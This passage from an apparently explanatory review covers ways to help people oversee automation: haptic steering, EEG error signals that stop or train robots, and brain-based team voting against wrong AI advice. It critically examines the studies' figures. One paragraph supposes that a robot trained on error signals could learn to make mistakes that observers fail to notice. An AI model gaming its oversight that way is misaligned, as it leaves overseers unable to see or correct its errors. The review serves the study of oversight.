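|---|---|---|
| None | 44 cm | 46 cm |
| Normal | 34 cm | 56 cm |
| Twice as strong | 27 cm | 68 cm |

Stronger guidance helped drivers more while it was on but made them stray more when it stopped, though only the strong version was clearly worse than no guidance after the shutdown. The effect faded within seconds. Drivers usually noticed when continuous guidance stopped. Another version pushed only when the car was about to stray more than half a metre, and most drivers did not notice when it stopped because they had rarely felt it.

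In both experiments the automation stopped working, but an overseer also has to deal with automation that keeps working and does the wrong thing. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In every automated drive, it steered without warning towards a motorcyclist it had supposedly failed to detect, and would have hit them if the driver had done nothing. Each person drove four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control, in which applying more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque to the wheel switched the automation off until the driver relaxed.

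Drivers reacted sooner with haptic shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and their strongest push on the wheel was weaker. The difference in reaction time is probably overstated, because George and colleagues measured reactions differently in the two modes. With shared control, they counted the moment when the driver's torque opposed the motor's, so someone who was just holding the wheel still as the motor began to turn it might count as having reacted. The smallest time to collision is better evidence, because they measured it the same way in both modes. It was also longer with shared control, but only by 0.35 standard deviations. The drivers knew the automation might make mistakes, and it made one in every automated drive, so they were probably more alert than they would be after months without a failure.

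Keeping a person on the wheel can make a collision more likely when the machine is right. De Winter cites a simulator experiment in which the automation had to swerve around a pedestrian. In some runs it steered correctly, and in others it was programmed to steer into oncoming traffic. Assuming that the automation would be correct in 99% of real emergencies, he calculates that 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Drivers with haptic guidance sometimes prevented collisions the automation would have caused, but they also spoiled many swerves that would have worked.

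The 99% is an assumption, and de Winter argues that automation alone would still be better at 75%. An emergency swerve is a hard case for shared control because the driver has so little time to judge whether the machine is right. Petermeijer concludes that traded control suits simple environments where the automation rarely fails or can warn the driver early, while shared control suits more complex ones where the driver often needs to correct the automation and has time to do so. This division is reasonable, but the curves he draws to support it are hypothetical.

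### What force leaves out

Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues (2019) point out in *Complementing Haptic Shared Control with visual feedback for obstacle avoidance* that forces on the wheel can communicate what the automation is doing now, but not what it plans to do in a few seconds. Their simulated car travelled at 24 metres a second, so if its software had planned a swerve to begin in two seconds, the car would have covered 48 metres before the driver felt anything.

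They tried adding a visual display from their laboratory at Delft. It drew a curve on the road ahead to show where the car would go if it kept turning at its current rate, and arcs to show how sharply the car could turn. The arcs turned red if they led off the road. Twenty-six drivers had to avoid boxes that appeared in their lane, some of them only 1.85 seconds away. The table gives average results for these urgent cases, and the rate of steering corrections on straight, empty stretches of road.

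| Condition | Gap between car and box | Time to move 1 metre sideways | Steering corrections per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 1.13 m | 1.52 s | 0.49 |
| Display only | 0.99 m | 1.56 s | 0.21 |
| Haptic guidance only | 1.35 m | 1.47 s | 0.34 |
| Both | 1.26 m | 1.47 s | 0.18 |

Adding the display to the guidance made steering calmer on the straights, but drivers responded no sooner and passed slightly closer to the boxes. They may have judged the car's path more accurately and felt able to leave less room. Nobody hit a box, so the experiment cannot show which condition was safest.

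The display showed the car's predicted path and physical limits but not the automation's plan, so it did not fill the gap that Vreugdenhil and colleagues had identified. They suggest displaying the plan separately in future. The experiment also did not test oversight of a faulty machine, since the guidance followed a prerecorded path around every box.

A wheel that exerts no torque is even harder to interpret. In the equation, the motor's torque is zero when the wheel is at the target angle, but also when the system is off and the stiffness is therefore zero. If the car is heading straight for a pedestrian the software has not detected, the target is straight ahead and the wheel feels the same as it does on an empty road. The driver could feel the mistake in the motorcyclist experiment because the automation steered towards the danger, but when the automation wrongly does nothing, the driver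 has to see the danger. De Winter adds that guidance can be too faint to feel even when it is working, so cars on sale also use status lights.

The feel of the wheel can also give drivers a false idea of the machine. In George and colleagues' experiment, the less the driver and the motor pushed against each other, the more strongly drivers agreed that the car had understood their intentions. The car could not have understood them, because it followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to anyone. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to make people feel understood. That should worry anyone who hopes operators will sense when a machine's goals differ from their own.

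Drivers' sense of control was no better a guide, since those who reported more control in a given drive tended to have reacted later to the failure. George and colleagues had predicted the opposite and are unsure why this happened. One explanation they suggest is that a late reaction requires a bigger movement, which feels more like being in control. Petermeijer raises a related concern that, with long-term use, drivers might keep their hands on the wheel without paying attention.

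A remote operator would also have to contend with delay. With a half-second delay, the operator of a car travelling at 24 metres a second would feel what the motor had been doing 12 metres back. The University of Michigan's *Who's the Boss?* describes a simulator project that added such delays to haptic shared control and explored reducing their effect with software that predicts the vehicle's motion. With such software, the operator would partly be feeling a prediction, which could be wrong in the unusual situations where oversight matters most.

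Steering is also unusually well suited to conveying intention by feel, because the driver and the automation choose from the same range of angles. Any disagreement between them has a size and a direction, which a motor can convey as a push on the wheel. The driver feels the motor because the wheel physically joins them, whereas an AI copilot in a brain-controlled device can act without the user feeling its contribution. Bashkansky's wish to feel what her coding agent feels would be harder to satisfy, because the difference between deleting a file and keeping it has no size or direction for a motor to convey. An engineer could make a handle stiffen as the agent's estimated risk rose, but the operator would still have to read the screen to find out what the agent was about to do.

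## Robots that read an observer's brain for signs of error

An EEG cap can carry information from a person to a machine, the reverse of what a haptic steering wheel does. Researchers have built robots that stop or change course when an observer's brain responds as it does to a mistake, without the observer having to press a button or even decide to object. Some have also used this brain response to train robots, which is one form of what Long calls an alignment aid.

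### The error-related potential

The error-related potential (ErrP) is a brief change in voltage in an EEG recording. According to Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, the voltage over the front and middle of the head usually dips within about 80 milliseconds of a person's own wrong choice, and a larger rise follows between 200 and 500 milliseconds. When people learn of an error from feedback, the dip usually comes 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback.

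Robot designers like error-related potentials (ErrPs) because observers don't have to learn to produce them. In MIT's account of her team's work, the roboticist Daniela Rus says the observer only has to "mentally agree or disagree" with the robot.

The signal is extremely faint, however. Researchers can average many trials to cancel out the noise, but a robot has to decide from a single one. The signal also carries little information about what went wrong. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes an experiment in which people moved a cursor with a joystick, sometimes with jitter added to what they saw. Software could distinguish the errors in either condition from error-free movement, but could not tell the two sets of errors apart.

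### The Baxter experiment

In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues at Boston University and MIT used ErrPs to correct a robot while it was moving. Each observer sat half a metre from Baxter, an industrial robot, with one possible target on the left and another on the right. A light showed the observer which target was correct. The software then picked a target at random, with a 70% chance of choosing the correct one, and Baxter moved its arm sideways to show the choice. The arm released a switch as it left the table, which marked the moment when the observer could first see where the arm was going.

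From that moment the system recorded 800 milliseconds of EEG through 48 electrodes. It filtered the recording and kept the signals from the nine electrodes over the centre of the head, where ErrPs are strongest. It compared the result with the same person's average responses to correct and incorrect choices, and reduced it to 199 numbers. A linear model, trained on the first 50 trials of the session, combined these into one score. If the score passed a threshold, Baxter switched to the other target and its screen showed an embarrassed face. Otherwise Baxter kept reaching for the original target. The calculation took 10 to 30 milliseconds once the recording was complete.

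Salazar-Gomez and colleagues set the threshold to minimise a cost:

cost = √[ 0.7 × (1 − sensitivity)² + 0.3 × (1 − specificity)² ]

Sensitivity is the share of errors the detector catches, and specificity is the share of correct actions it doesn't flag. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.6 has a cost of 0.28. Swapping the two figures raises the cost to 0.35, because the formula gives missed errors more weight than false alarms. The researchers chose this weighting because a missed error could damage a process or injure someone.

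The closed-loop results, in which the brain signal controlled the robot, come from four people and exclude a fifth, who had been meditating. When the researchers reanalysed these recordings offline, using all the data and with no time pressure, the classifier was right in 64% of trials, compared with 56% by chance. It did worse in real time, when it had fewer trials to learn from.

With only two targets, Baxter ended up at the correct one exactly when the classifier was right. With a classifier that was 64% accurate, Baxter would have done slightly worse than if it had ignored the observer, because its first choice was correct 70% of the time. This comparison is a little harsh, since the researchers chose the 70% figure and deliberately set the detector to flag errors readily. A robot choosing at random would have benefited from the detector, but a detector that performs better than chance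 can still make a fairly reliable robot less reliable.

The observers' second reaction was more promising. When Baxter misread the signal and moved to the wrong target, the observer's brain responded again, about twice as strongly. In trials where Baxter had first chosen correctly, an offline classifier could tell with 87% accuracy whether the robot had then wrongly switched, compared with 58% by chance. Where Baxter had first chosen wrongly, accuracy was 83%, but chance was 73%. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues think the second reaction was stronger because people were engaged in the task and knew the robot was supposed to obey them. They did not test using this reaction to correct Baxter in real time.

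### Adding muscle signals

The same group then gave the observer a deliberate way to intervene. In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*, DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had Baxter choose one of three drilling points on a mock aircraft fuselage. If the system detected an ErrP, the robot stopped and a light showed its current choice. The observer then flicked a wrist left or right to move the selection, and forearm electrodes detected the muscle activity. The observer could also interrupt the robot with a gesture at any time, and so could still catch an error if the system missed the ErrP.

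Seven untrained people used the system, which had learned only from other people's recordings, and raised the share of correct choices from 69.5% to 97.3%. The gestures probably account for most of the improvement. Achanccaray and colleagues put the system's accuracy at detecting error-related potentials (ErrPs) at about 54%, measured in only two participants. The gesture detector missed about a third of left gestures and 15% of right ones, but users could repeat them, and it falsely reported a gesture only 17 times in five hours.

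The brain signal did not appear to save time either. Trials in which the user corrected the robot after a detected ErrP took 8.2 seconds longer than undisturbed ones, while those in which the user interrupted with a gesture alone took 5.6 seconds longer. The two sets of trials may have differed in other ways, so the brain signal may not have caused the extra delay. Neither Baxter experiment compared the EEG cap with an ordinary stop button, which many people can press in less than the 800 milliseconds the system spent recording. A shorter recording might give the cap an advantage. One study of emergency detection in robot assembly, included in Achanccaray and colleagues' review, found that 250 milliseconds of EEG worked best.

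### Turning the reaction into a reward

An unreliable detector may do less damage in training, where a robot learns from thousands of signals and some of the errors cancel out. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to choose those that earn a reward. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* reports a 2017 experiment in which a real robot learned which action a person wanted in response to each hand gesture, using live ErrPs as its reward. The detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 90%, ranging from 73% to 98% between people. EEG can therefore do better than the 64% reached with Baxter.

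Researchers at Korea University applied the idea to a harder task. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a red can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. A neural network estimated from EEG the probability p that the observer had seen an error, and the reward was:

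reward = 1 − p

An action with a 90% chance of having looked wrong earned 0.1, and one with a 20% chance earned 0.8. The software added this to rewards from the task itself. For comparison, the researchers trained one set of arms with sparse rewards, which came only from finishing the task and avoiding collisions. They trained another with engineered rewards, which also scored every movement by how closely it followed an ideal path. Late in training, the arms succeeded in these shares of their attempts:

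| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 |
| Sparse plus brain signal | 0.39 |
| Engineered | 0.54 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise that the method worked even with weak detectors and that nobody had to design a path or label examples by hand. This is an advantage in tasks where people can recognise a bad movement but can't write a rule for it.

However, the EEG came from recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot, not the simulated arm. The recordings appear to come from the experiment in *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction*, in which people guessed whether a robot would turn its head left, right or up, and the robot then moved at random. The software must therefore have used some rule to match the recorded reactions to the arm's movements. The result shows that a robot can learn from a signal as noisy as EEG, but not that people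 watching an arm would react to the right movements or keep reacting through 150,000 steps of training.

A second study from the same university varied how much the brain signal counted. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the formula so that a likely error earned a negative reward:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

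With α at 0.3, an action loses 0.12 if it has a 90% chance of looking wrong and gains 0.09 if it has a 20% chance. The arms trained for longer than in the earlier study, so even the ones without the brain signal sometimes succeeded.

| Weight on the brain signal (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
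| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

At the highest weight, the arm collided least but completed its task least often. Kim and colleagues call this overly cautious, but suggest it might be useful where mistakes have serious consequences. The collision counts varied so much between runs that the differences may be due to chance. The best weight is also uncertain, because the earlier study, which used a different formula, got its highest returns at 0.7. Still, the formula gives a clear reason to expect caution, because a robot that barely moves gives an observer little to object to and so can collect small rewards indefinitely.

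Other researchers have tried to avoid live EEG, or EEG altogether. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposes using fNIRS, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain with near-infrared light, because EEG signals are brief and easily contaminated. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded EEG from 20 people in a driving simulator as the car in front braked suddenly. They then trained a network to predict, with 82% accuracy, whether a driver's brain would respond strongly, using only the road scene. A self-driving program could learn from these predictions without anyone connected to an EEG, losing reward whenever it entered a scene likely to provoke a strong response.

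The signal here was the P3, a broader response to surprising events than the ErrP. In the braking scenario, the program trained with this signal scored 79 out of 100. A program trained on about ten hours of people's choices between pairs of video clips scored 66, and one trained without human input scored 16. Scores varied widely between the five training runs, so the lead over the video-clip method is uncertain, but the gain over training without human input is large.

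### Limiting the response with fixed rules

Oklahoma State University is developing a system for people who control robots remotely in places such as nuclear sites and the deep sea. According to the university's *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026), the robot will slow down, stop or hand control back to the operator when it detects an error-related potential (ErrP). To shorten calibration, the team trains a general model of brain signals and then adjusts it to each user. Hemanth Manjunatha, who leads the work, argues that the brain reacts to an error faster than a hand can move to fix it, so the robot gets a warning before it hits something.

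The robot must also obey rules written in Signal Temporal Logic, a mathematical language for setting requirements on a system's measurements over time. A rule might require the gripper always to stay at least 20 centimetres from a pipe, or the arm's speed to fall below a set limit within half a second of an alarm. Engineers can check a planned movement against these rules before the robot makes it.

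Using a noisy signal this way is better than using it to choose the robot's target. A false ErrP might cause an unnecessary stop, but it couldn't make the gripper hit the pipe, and the pipe rule would still hold if the detector missed a real ErrP. The protection covers only dangers that someone has written a rule for, but Manjunatha wants a person involved because robots meet situations nobody foresaw. In those situations, safety would again depend on the operator and the detector. The university has not yet published results.

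### When errors are rare

Most of the experiments in Achanccaray and colleagues' review staged a robot mistake in 20 to 35% of trials. A robot would have to make far fewer mistakes to be used outside the laboratory. Suppose that 1 action in 100 is wrong, and that the detector correctly classifies 80% of wrong actions and 80% of correct ones. Over 10,000 actions, the robot makes 100 errors and the detector catches 80 of them. It also raises 1,980 false alarms, on 20% of the 9,900 correct actions. Only 80 of the 2,060 alarms are real, or about 1 in 26.

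In general, if e is the share of actions that are wrong:

share of alarms that are real = (e × sensitivity) / [ e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity) ]

The table applies this calculation to the 80% detector and to one that researchers have tested in real time. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, had 15 people steer a robotic arm that sometimes stopped responding unexpectedly. Their system monitored the EEG continuously and didn't need to know when an error might occur. It had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 86.8%. The calculation treats each trial as one action.

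| Actions that are wrong | Real alarms, 80% detector | Real alarms, Lopes-Dias and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 69% |
| 10% | 31% | 37% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The same detector that looks useful in a laboratory would therefore be wrong almost every time it interrupted a robot that rarely makes mistakes. If each false alarm stopped the robot for five seconds, the 1,980 false alarms in the example would stop it for nearly three hours in total, and operators would have good reason to switch the detector off.

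The second reaction in the Baxter experiment could partly remedy this. The robot could respond visibly to every alarm while a second detector checks whether the observer objects to the response. If that detector were right 85% of the time, it would leave 297 of the 1,980 false alarms and 68 of the 80 real ones, so about 1 in 5 of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes that the two detectors fail independently, but a distracted observer or loose electrodes could affect both. The robot would also briefly do the wrong thing after each false alarm, which is acceptable when it is choosing between two bins but not when it is drilling.

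The rarity of errors might make error-related potentials (ErrPs) easier to detect, since Zhuang and colleagues note that the brain usually responds more strongly to infrequent events. But other conditions of real supervision weaken the signal. Achanccaray and colleagues describe one experiment in which mental arithmetic reduced people's ErrPs to a robot that stopped unexpectedly, and another in which ErrPs shrank as people grew bored with guiding a robot through a maze. In Zhuang and colleagues' study, drivers had a much weaker brain response to the car in front when an AI handled the brakes than when they had to brake themselves. This is a serious problem for oversight, because people who supervise automated systems are usually in the same position as the drivers who left the braking to the AI.

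Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* that ErrPs are also harder to decode when feedback from different senses conflicts. Participants received feedback by sight, sound and touch as they watched movement through a maze. An operator may face a similar conflict when a sensor fails and the camera shows one thing while the alarm signals another.

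### What the signal leaves out

An EEG cap adds nothing to what the observer knows. In the Baxter experiment, a light showed the right answer, so anyone paying attention could see a mistake. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had no such cue, and when they missed a defect they usually felt confident in the code. Someone who thinks the code is fine has no reason to produce an ErrP. However, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues say the signal can appear when a person has recognised an error only unconsciously, so a cap might one day flag a defect that a programmer half noticed. The robot experiments didn't test this, because their errors were sudden and visible.

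Speed is also a drawback, because the cap picks up the reaction before the person has thought about what they saw. A robot arm might swerve and startle its operator, who then sees that it has avoided a loose cable. With a button, the operator could have waited and decided not to press it, but the cap has already sent the alarm. Manjunatha regards this immediacy as the main attraction and describes the signal as an instinctive "Oh no!" moment. In DelPreto and colleagues' design, the reaction only pauses the robot, and the operator then uses a deliberate gesture to decide what it does next. This keeps most of the benefit at less risk, though pausing is not always safe, for instance when the machine is a car on a motorway.

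An ErrP occurs without deliberation, before the machine has had time to explain its action, so a persuasive account of why the swerve was necessary cannot change the reaction. This helps keep the signal independent of the machine. But the reaction also depends on the observer's expectations, which people learn partly from the machine. An operator who has watched a robot pass too close to a pipe a hundred times may stop reacting.

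Training a robot on error-related potentials (ErrPs) could teach it to avoid surprising people instead of avoiding harm. In Lopes-Dias and colleagues' experiment, the robot provoked ErrPs by halting, which hurt nobody. A robot that halted because it had detected a hazard the operator couldn't see might provoke the same response and lose reward for it, while a dangerous habit the operator was used to would go unpenalized. A robot can also reduce the number of ErrPs either by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to notice. The Korea University experiments could not have revealed the second kind of learning because no one was watching the robot.

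Researchers partly address this problem by combining the brain signal with direct penalties for harm. Both Korea University studies penalised collisions, and Zhuang and colleagues' driving program lost 100 points for each one. Adding the predicted brain response made that program much better at avoiding crashes, which shows that surprise can be a useful guide to danger. However, the surprising event in that scenario was a car braking directly ahead, so surprise and danger nearly always occurred together. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor is specific to the scenarios it learned from. Only the direct penalties would discourage danger that builds up gradually or looks routine, and the designers would have to know what to penalise.

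## Drone operators given wrong advice by an AI

An observer's brain often registers a robot's sudden, visible mistake, but operators who have accepted bad advice from an AI may not realise anything has gone wrong. Researchers in the UK have tested whether EEG can help these operators too, using a collaborative BCI, which combines several people's brain signals to reach one decision.

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) reports that wrong advice lowered the accuracy of an eight-person drone team's majority vote to 44%, while a team decision based only on brain signals was 98% accurate. The 44% figure is believable and important, but there are good reasons to doubt the 98% figure.

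### The surveillance task

Seventeen people wearing virtual-reality headsets and 32-electrode EEG caps watched the view from a drone flying 25 metres above a landscape. An object appeared every 300 metres, and a targeting frame marked it for two and a half seconds. In that time, participants had to press one button for a target or another for a non-target. They then rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

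Each person judged 150 objects in daylight (low workload) and 150 with half the light and a lower sun (high workload). The high-workload condition made the objects harder to see but didn't give people more to do.

The AI's advice was the colour of the frame, red for a target and blue for a non-target. The researchers built wrong colours into the experiment and call them "deception", but no AI was trying to mislead anyone. Participants knew the advice could be wrong. Judging by the overall scores, it was right about five times in six.

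For each object, the software took the EEG from 0.2 seconds before the frame appeared to 0.8 seconds after. It calculated six features at each electrode, including the peak voltage and the strength of three frequency bands, which gave 192 numbers. It kept the five that best predicted whether the person's answer was right. A support vector machine, a standard program that finds a boundary between two groups of examples, then learned to separate each person's right decisions from their wrong ones. The software then had to convert its predictions into votes for target or non-target, presumably by keeping the answers it predicted to be right and reversing the others.

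### Combining eight judgments

The participants never worked as a team. Baker and colleagues simulated teams afterwards by combining the recordings of people who had judged the same object. They tried all 24,310 ways of choosing eight people from 17. Most of their methods amount to a weighted vote:

team score = Σ (weight × vote)

Each vote is +1 for a target or −1 for a non-target, multiplied by a weight, and the sign of the total decides. In a majority vote every weight is 1, while here the weight is the voter's confidence. If five people say "target" with a confidence of 0.4 each and three say "non-target" with a confidence of 0.9 each, the score is 2.0 − 2.7 = −0.7, so the minority wins.

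Baker and colleagues compared eight methods. Four used only people's votes, weighted equally, by speed, by stated confidence, or by both speed and confidence. One used only the classifier's predictions, weighted by their distance from the decision boundary. Three combined human and brain-based votes in equal parts. The table gives the accuracy of eight-person teams in dim light for five of the methods.

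| Method | AI right | AI wrong | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 99.4% | 44.0% | 89.7% |
| Stated confidence | 99.2% | 51.1% | 90.8% |
| Brain signals only | 89.3% | 98.4% | 90.9% |
| Confidence and brain signals | 99.6% | 78.8% | 96.0% |
| Speed, confidence and brain signals | 99.8% | 75.7% | 95.5% |

Relying on brain signals alone lowers accuracy by ten percentage points when the AI is right. On these figures, it does better than a majority vote only if the AI is wrong more than about 16% of the time, and few people would keep using an AI that is wrong that often. The mixed methods avoid this loss and would be the more useful result if the brain-based part proved valid.

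### Why a vote fails when everyone has the same adviser

Voting improves accuracy because people who err independently rarely make the same mistake together. If each of eight people is right with probability p, and a coin toss settles ties, the chance that the team is right is:

P = Σ (k = 5 to 8) C(8,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(8−k) + ½ × C(8,4) × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁴

C(8,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the eight people are right. Voting helps only if p is above one half. Below that, it makes the team less accurate than its average member.

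To apply it here, we need to know how accurate individuals were with right and wrong cues, which we can work out from the two-person teams' results. A pair scores 1 if both members are right, 0 if both are wrong and ½ on average if they disagree, which is the average of the two members' own scores. Pairs were right 91.7% of the time when the AI was right and 44.4% of the time when it was wrong, so the average individual's accuracy was the same in each case.

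| Situation | Each person's accuracy | Eight people voting, by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared adviser | 84% | 98.5% | not tested |
| Shared adviser, right | 92% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Shared adviser, wrong | 44% | 37% | 44.0% |
| Shared adviser, right five times in six | 84% | 89% | 89.7% |

The people in the first and last rows are equally accurate on average. In the first row, their errors are scattered, and the team gets 1.5% of its decisions wrong. In the last row, the errors cluster on the trials where the AI misleads everyone at once, and the team gets 11% wrong. Adding members doesn't help on those trials, since pairs scored 44.4% with wrong cues and teams of eight scored 44.0%.

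Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) later used a similar task in dim light, and their paper, *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality*, describes no AI advice. Their participants were right 77.6% of the time, which gives a rough baseline for the effect of the advice. Against that baseline, right cues raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points and wrong cues lowered it by about 33. The comparison is between different experiments, but the drop is large enough to count as strong automation bias.

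### Whether the brain kept the right answer

Baker and colleagues argue that early brain activity is "insulated" from the AI's influence, so it preserves what the operator saw even when the operator's answer does not. They add that the brain-only team beat its own best member, who averaged 92%. That comparison is unfair because the baseline uses each person's score over all trials. The paper therefore gives the average individual's accuracy as 84.4% whether the AI was right or wrong, although the average with wrong cues was 44%. The best member's 92% also barely changes between right and wrong cues, so it does not show how well anyone resisted bad advice.

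The timing of the recording weakens the claim that the EEG signal is insulated from the AI's advice. The coloured frame appeared at the start of the 0.8-second window, so the EEG recorded operators' brain activity when they could already see the AI's answer. An insulated signal should also be about equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong, but this one was 98% accurate when the AI was wrong and 89% accurate when it was right.

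How the classifier was trained might explain this odd pattern. It learned from all of a person's errors and an equal number of their right answers, to balance the two groups. The researchers chose its settings by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. But they applied the finished classifier to all of each person's trials, apparently including those it had learned from.

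In dim light, each person would have made about 14 errors on the 25 trials with wrong cues and 10 on the other 125. If Baker and colleagues trained a separate classifier for dim light, as their separate lists of features suggest, its 48 training examples would have included about 16 of the 25 wrong-cue trials but only 32 of the 125 right-cue trials. It would then do best on wrong cues partly because it had been trained on most of those trials. This is an inference from an ambiguous description, which also mentions a separate test set. Outsiders cannot easily check it because the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which funded the work, restricts access to the data.

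Another result cited in favour of the brain signal is evidence against it. When the cues were wrong, people's stated confidence correlated weakly with being right (r = 0.194) and the classifier's confidence did not correlate with it at all (r = 0.017), so on this measure people's own confidence was the better guide. Baker and colleagues take the difference as proof that brain and behaviour had diverged. But a number unrelated to correctness is useless as a weight, so the 98% would have to come entirely from the classifier's predictions of "right" or "wrong".

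The group's papers also differ on where the signal comes from. In 2025 the most informative feature in dim light was the peak voltage at an electrode low on the left side of the forehead, and most of the next few were also at the front of the head. Baker and colleagues interpreted these features as signs of effortful thought, and said that the BCI switched to them in response to deception. However, they had compared dim light with daylight rather than wrong cues with right ones. Their next paper left out the frontal electrodes to avoid contamination from the eyes and face muscles. In the experiment without AI advice, the most important electrodes were at the back of the head, which suggests visual perception. These results do not support a single account of how a brain signal could remain unaffected by an AI's wrong advice, though the brain may well carry several useful signals.

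The statistical tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. They treat more than seven million simulated team decisions as data, but all the decisions come from 17 people, and two eight-person teams share nearly four members on average. Each person also saw only about 25 wrong cues in dim light.

### Earlier collaborative BCIs

Riccardo Poli and Caterina Cinel, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, had worked on collaborative brain-computer interfaces for more than a decade, with much more modest earlier results. In *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* (2014), Poli, Valeriani and Cinel asked ten people whether two briefly shown sets of shapes matched. People voted by pressing a button, and the EEG only determined how much each vote counted. Individuals were wrong 12.5% of the time. Groups of eight were wrong 4.31% of the time with a simple majority vote, 3.92%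 with votes weighted by response speed, which needs no electrodes, and 3.67% with votes weighted by EEG. The researchers tested their method on trials the software had not learned from.

Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. In groups of three, where a two-way vote cannot tie, the brain-weighted error rate was 7.36%, slightly worse than the 7.23% for majority voting. The 2025 study tested only teams of two, four, six and eight, where votes can tie, which favours any method that breaks ties better than chance.

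*Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (Valeriani, Cinel and Poli, 2017) better supports the idea that a brain signal can stay informative despite outside influence. Participants looked for a polar bear among penguins in pictures shown for a quarter of a second each. People working alone were wrong 22.6% of the time. Others worked in pairs, saw their partner's answer and confidence after each picture, and could then change their own answer. Even their first answers were wrong 33.7% of the time. Their stated confidence no longer clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but an estimate based on EEG and response time still did.

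The influence in that experiment came from a person, not an AI, and the estimate was based partly on response time. The brain-assisted method did not significantly outperform a majority vote for the seven real pairs, but it did when the researchers later combined pairs into larger groups.

*Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* notes that the best way to combine several people's EEG is often to give each person a classifier and let the classifiers vote. But *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021) reports that teams relying on such decoders did substantially worse than equally large teams pressing buttons, because the decoders often misread what people meant. The researchers therefore kept the button presses and used EEG only to weight them. This improved accuracy in both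 of their tests, which involved spotting helmets and caps in dark video scenes. A brain-only team that is 98% accurate would be a remarkable advance on that work, and a claim to have built one needs correspondingly good evidence.

### Later tests by the same group

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared two AIs in the drone task, both in dim light. One gave advice immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the other took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. The study is probably not an independent replication of the 2025 study, since its 17 participants have the same average age, sex ratio and exclusions. The table shows what happened when each AI was wrong. The team votes are weighted by response speed.

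| Accuracy with wrong advice | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Brain signal, one person | 70.1% | 75.8% |
| Eight people | 74.1% | 100% |
| Eight people, with brain signals added | 81.8% | not given |

This time the predictions came from trials held out of training, and the brain signal's advantage was much smaller. Even this estimate may be too high, because the software searched for the part of the session and the range of response times in which each person's signal was clearest. It is also unclear why the votes were so accurate, since eight independent people with these individual accuracies would reach only about 50% and 73%. Weighting the votes by speed may have helped, or missed responses may have lowered the individual scores without counting as votes. The perfect score is also based on few AI errors, since an AI that is right 90% of the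 time errs only about 15 times in 150.

People resisted wrong advice better when it came late, probably because they had already begun to form their own view. The slow AI was also more accurate, so timing may not be the whole explanation. Still, the result fits Sterz and colleagues' suggestion to withhold a machine's output until the person has made a judgment.

The experiment without AI advice is the most careful test of the brain signal itself. Baker and colleagues trained the classifier on 22 people and tested it on the twenty-third, repeating this so that each person was tested with a classifier trained only on the others. In dim light it was right 61.4% of the time, whereas always predicting that the person was right would have scored about 78%. It caught 46.3% of wrong decisions and falsely flagged 35.2% of right ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, of which 224 were wrong, it would flag 104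 of the wrong ones and 273 of the right ones, so a flag would raise the chance that a decision was wrong from 22% to only 28%.

A weak signal can still help when it is combined across many people. When simulated 16-person teams had tied votes in dim light, weighting the votes by brain signals gave the right answer 88.2% of the time, compared with 99.4% for weighting by stated confidence. In daylight, people made too few errors for the classifier to learn from, and eight-person teams weighted by brain signals were right on only about 10% of tied votes, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

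Baker and colleagues reply that a brain signal is available before the person presses a button, whereas people can report their confidence only afterwards. That would matter in an emergency. However, their software ended each recording 0.1 seconds before the person responded, and in live use, the time of the response would not be known in advance.

### Who checks the classifier

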